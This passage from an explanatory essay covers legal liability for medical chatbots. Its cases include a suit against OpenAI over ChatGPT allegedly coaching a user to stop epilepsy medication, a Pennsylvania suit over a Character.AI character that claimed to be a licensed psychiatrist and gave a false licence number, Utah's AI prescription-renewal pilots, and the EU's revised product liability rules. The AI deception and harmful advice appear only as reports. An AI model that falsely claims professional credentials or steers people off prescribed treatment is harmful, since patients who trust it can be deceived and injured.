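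Causation could be difficult to prove. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication. It helps her parents' case that, according to the complaint, the level of the drug in her blood was a fifth of the effective minimum. Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* reports that her neurologist would not have recommended stopping the drug. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and again pointed out that the model was no longer in use. It had not yet filed an answer in court when the suit was reported. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that eight states have filed their own suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users.

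The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, accuses Character.AI of practising medicine unlawfully. An investigator told Emilie, a "doctor of psychiatry" and one of millions of user-created characters on the company's site, that he felt sad and empty. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026), the character offered him an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave a false licence number. The state wants a court order to stop this and doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. A win would change what chatbots may claim about themselves, but it wouldn't compensate a patient.

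Character.AI declined to discuss Pennsylvania's suit but told Engadget that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). The case was still pending in August (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*). A healthcare lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* expects other states to bring similar claims if Pennsylvania wins. White (2026) found that characters on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked (*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*).

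However, the Pennsylvania suit depends heavily on the chatbot's false claim to be a doctor. ChatGPT could give the man the same bad advice without claiming a licence. The Nelson suit more directly tests whether giving such advice is itself unlicensed practice. In a similar case, a life insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence. JUCM's *Chatbots Practicing Medicine Poorly* reports that the insurer alleges ChatGPT advised a claimant to reopen a settled disability case and helped draft more than 40 legal filings.

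### Whose name is on the prescription in Utah

In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a clinician can be formally responsible for decisions she didn't make. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) quotes David Nau, a pharmacy professor, who says a Doctronic physician will be listed as the prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI makes the decision. Nau also says Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for any problems.

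In the agreement signed by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a provider who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. According to Holland & Knight, Utah gave another refill company, August AI, similar relief in October 2026, covering its nursing laws as well as its medical ones. A harmed patient can still sue Doctronic, because its agreement preserves all of the patient's legal remedies against the company. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed the agreement.

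So the named physician could lose a lawsuit over a renewal she never saw, but she would keep her licence. It seems fair not to discipline her for a decision she didn't make, but without the risk of losing her licence, she has less reason to be careful.

Doctronic told Fortune that it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself and holds it to the same legal standard as a clinician. Courts and legislators, not insurance policies, set the legal standard, but a policy can ensure there is money to pay a claim. Doctronic's obligations under its agreement with the state include having adequate financial resources but don't mention malpractice insurance. A state that wanted patients to rely on such a policy could require one, set a minimum payout, and publish what it excludes.

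Responsibility may also be harder to trace if the patient's regular doctor doesn't know about a renewal. Nau warns that she wouldn't find out unless she looked for it. Suppose Doctronic renews the man's lisinopril after his doctor decided to let it run out, and the doctor then prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for his boil. Each decision could look reasonable on its own, and the man would have to work out whether the doctor or Doctronic should have checked.

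### Who should pay as AI works more independently

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing AI and tying liability to the amount of supervision, according to Penn LDI's summary. The supervising clinician and her institution would be liable while the AI has a restricted licence or performs higher-risk tasks. Developers would become liable as the AI gains autonomy, for example on lower-risk tasks.

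This makes sense at the two extremes. If the NP reads every draft carefully, she can prevent the harm, and if nobody reads them, only the developer can. It is less clear who should pay when clinicians review prescriptions after release or read only a sample. Under Nolla Health's later phases in Utah, for instance, an acne drug could harm a patient weeks before a physician reviews the prescription. Holding that physician liable would punish her for harm she couldn't have prevented.

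The rule might also encourage companies to put a clinician in charge in name only. A developer that pays no damages when an NP signs off has a reason to hire one and give her only 90 seconds per case. A better rule would make the developer share liability from the start, and reduce the NP's share if the company limited her time or information.

Insurance could give developers a reason to be careful, because insurers charge more for riskier products. If each serious injury cost $500,000 in compensation, and one renewal in 125,000 caused such an injury, claims alone would use up Doctronic's entire $4 fee. Insurers may find these risks hard to price, though, because one faulty update could lead to claims from many patients at once.

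Under both approaches, the man would still have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the chatbot was defective. A no-fault scheme would pay him once he showed that the advice had injured him. The United States has a similar scheme for vaccines, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. New Zealand pays for treatment injuries regardless of fault and largely bars patients from suing for compensation. However, its cover for these injuries applies to treatment given or directed by a registered health professional, so the man would qualify more easily if an NP had approved his prescription.

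A chatbot fund would need a workable test of causation. A clinic can record who received a vaccine and when, but many people who ask a chatbot about a drug would have taken it anyway. The fund would need to review the conversation and decide whether the advice changed what the patient did. If all developers paid the same tax, they would also have less reason to prevent injuries, so the tax should be higher for companies whose products lead to more claims.

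### The European Union's new rules on software

The European Union is making it easier for patients to sue developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

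If the man lived in the EU, he could argue that a chatbot that ignores a well-known interaction is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes rules that would help him prove it. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. He would have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. He would also generally have to sue within ten years of the product going on sale, or 25 years if the injury took a long time to appear.

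The directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less because a third party also contributed to the damage, so the NP's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the patient. This is the clearest difference from American law, where the developer would try to put most of the blame on her. The patient could still receive less compensation if he had carelessly taken his wife's leftover tablets. The directive doesn't cover services such as the NP's review, so any claim against her would fall under national malpractice law.

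Developers will probably argue about what counts as the product, because the directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A company could say its software worked as designed and that the man was harmed by information. But a chatbot creates its answer from what he typed, so a bad answer seems much closer to a malfunction than to a misprint in a book. Offering the chatbot for free might not protect the company either. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that under Germany's draft law, open-source software loses its exemption if a company supplies it in exchange for personal data.

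The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification after that date may bring a product under the new ones. This matters for chatbots because companies often replace the underlying models.

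Many EU countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had done so by June 2026, while ten other states, including Germany, had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in early December that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the government said it would meet the deadline. A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until his country passes its law, he may have to rely on the old rules, perhaps with a court interpreting them as generously as it can.

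The EU had also planned a directive to make it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), so the rules for claims that depend on fault still vary from country to country. The UK may follow the EU on software. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI as products under the UK's strict liability rules. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.
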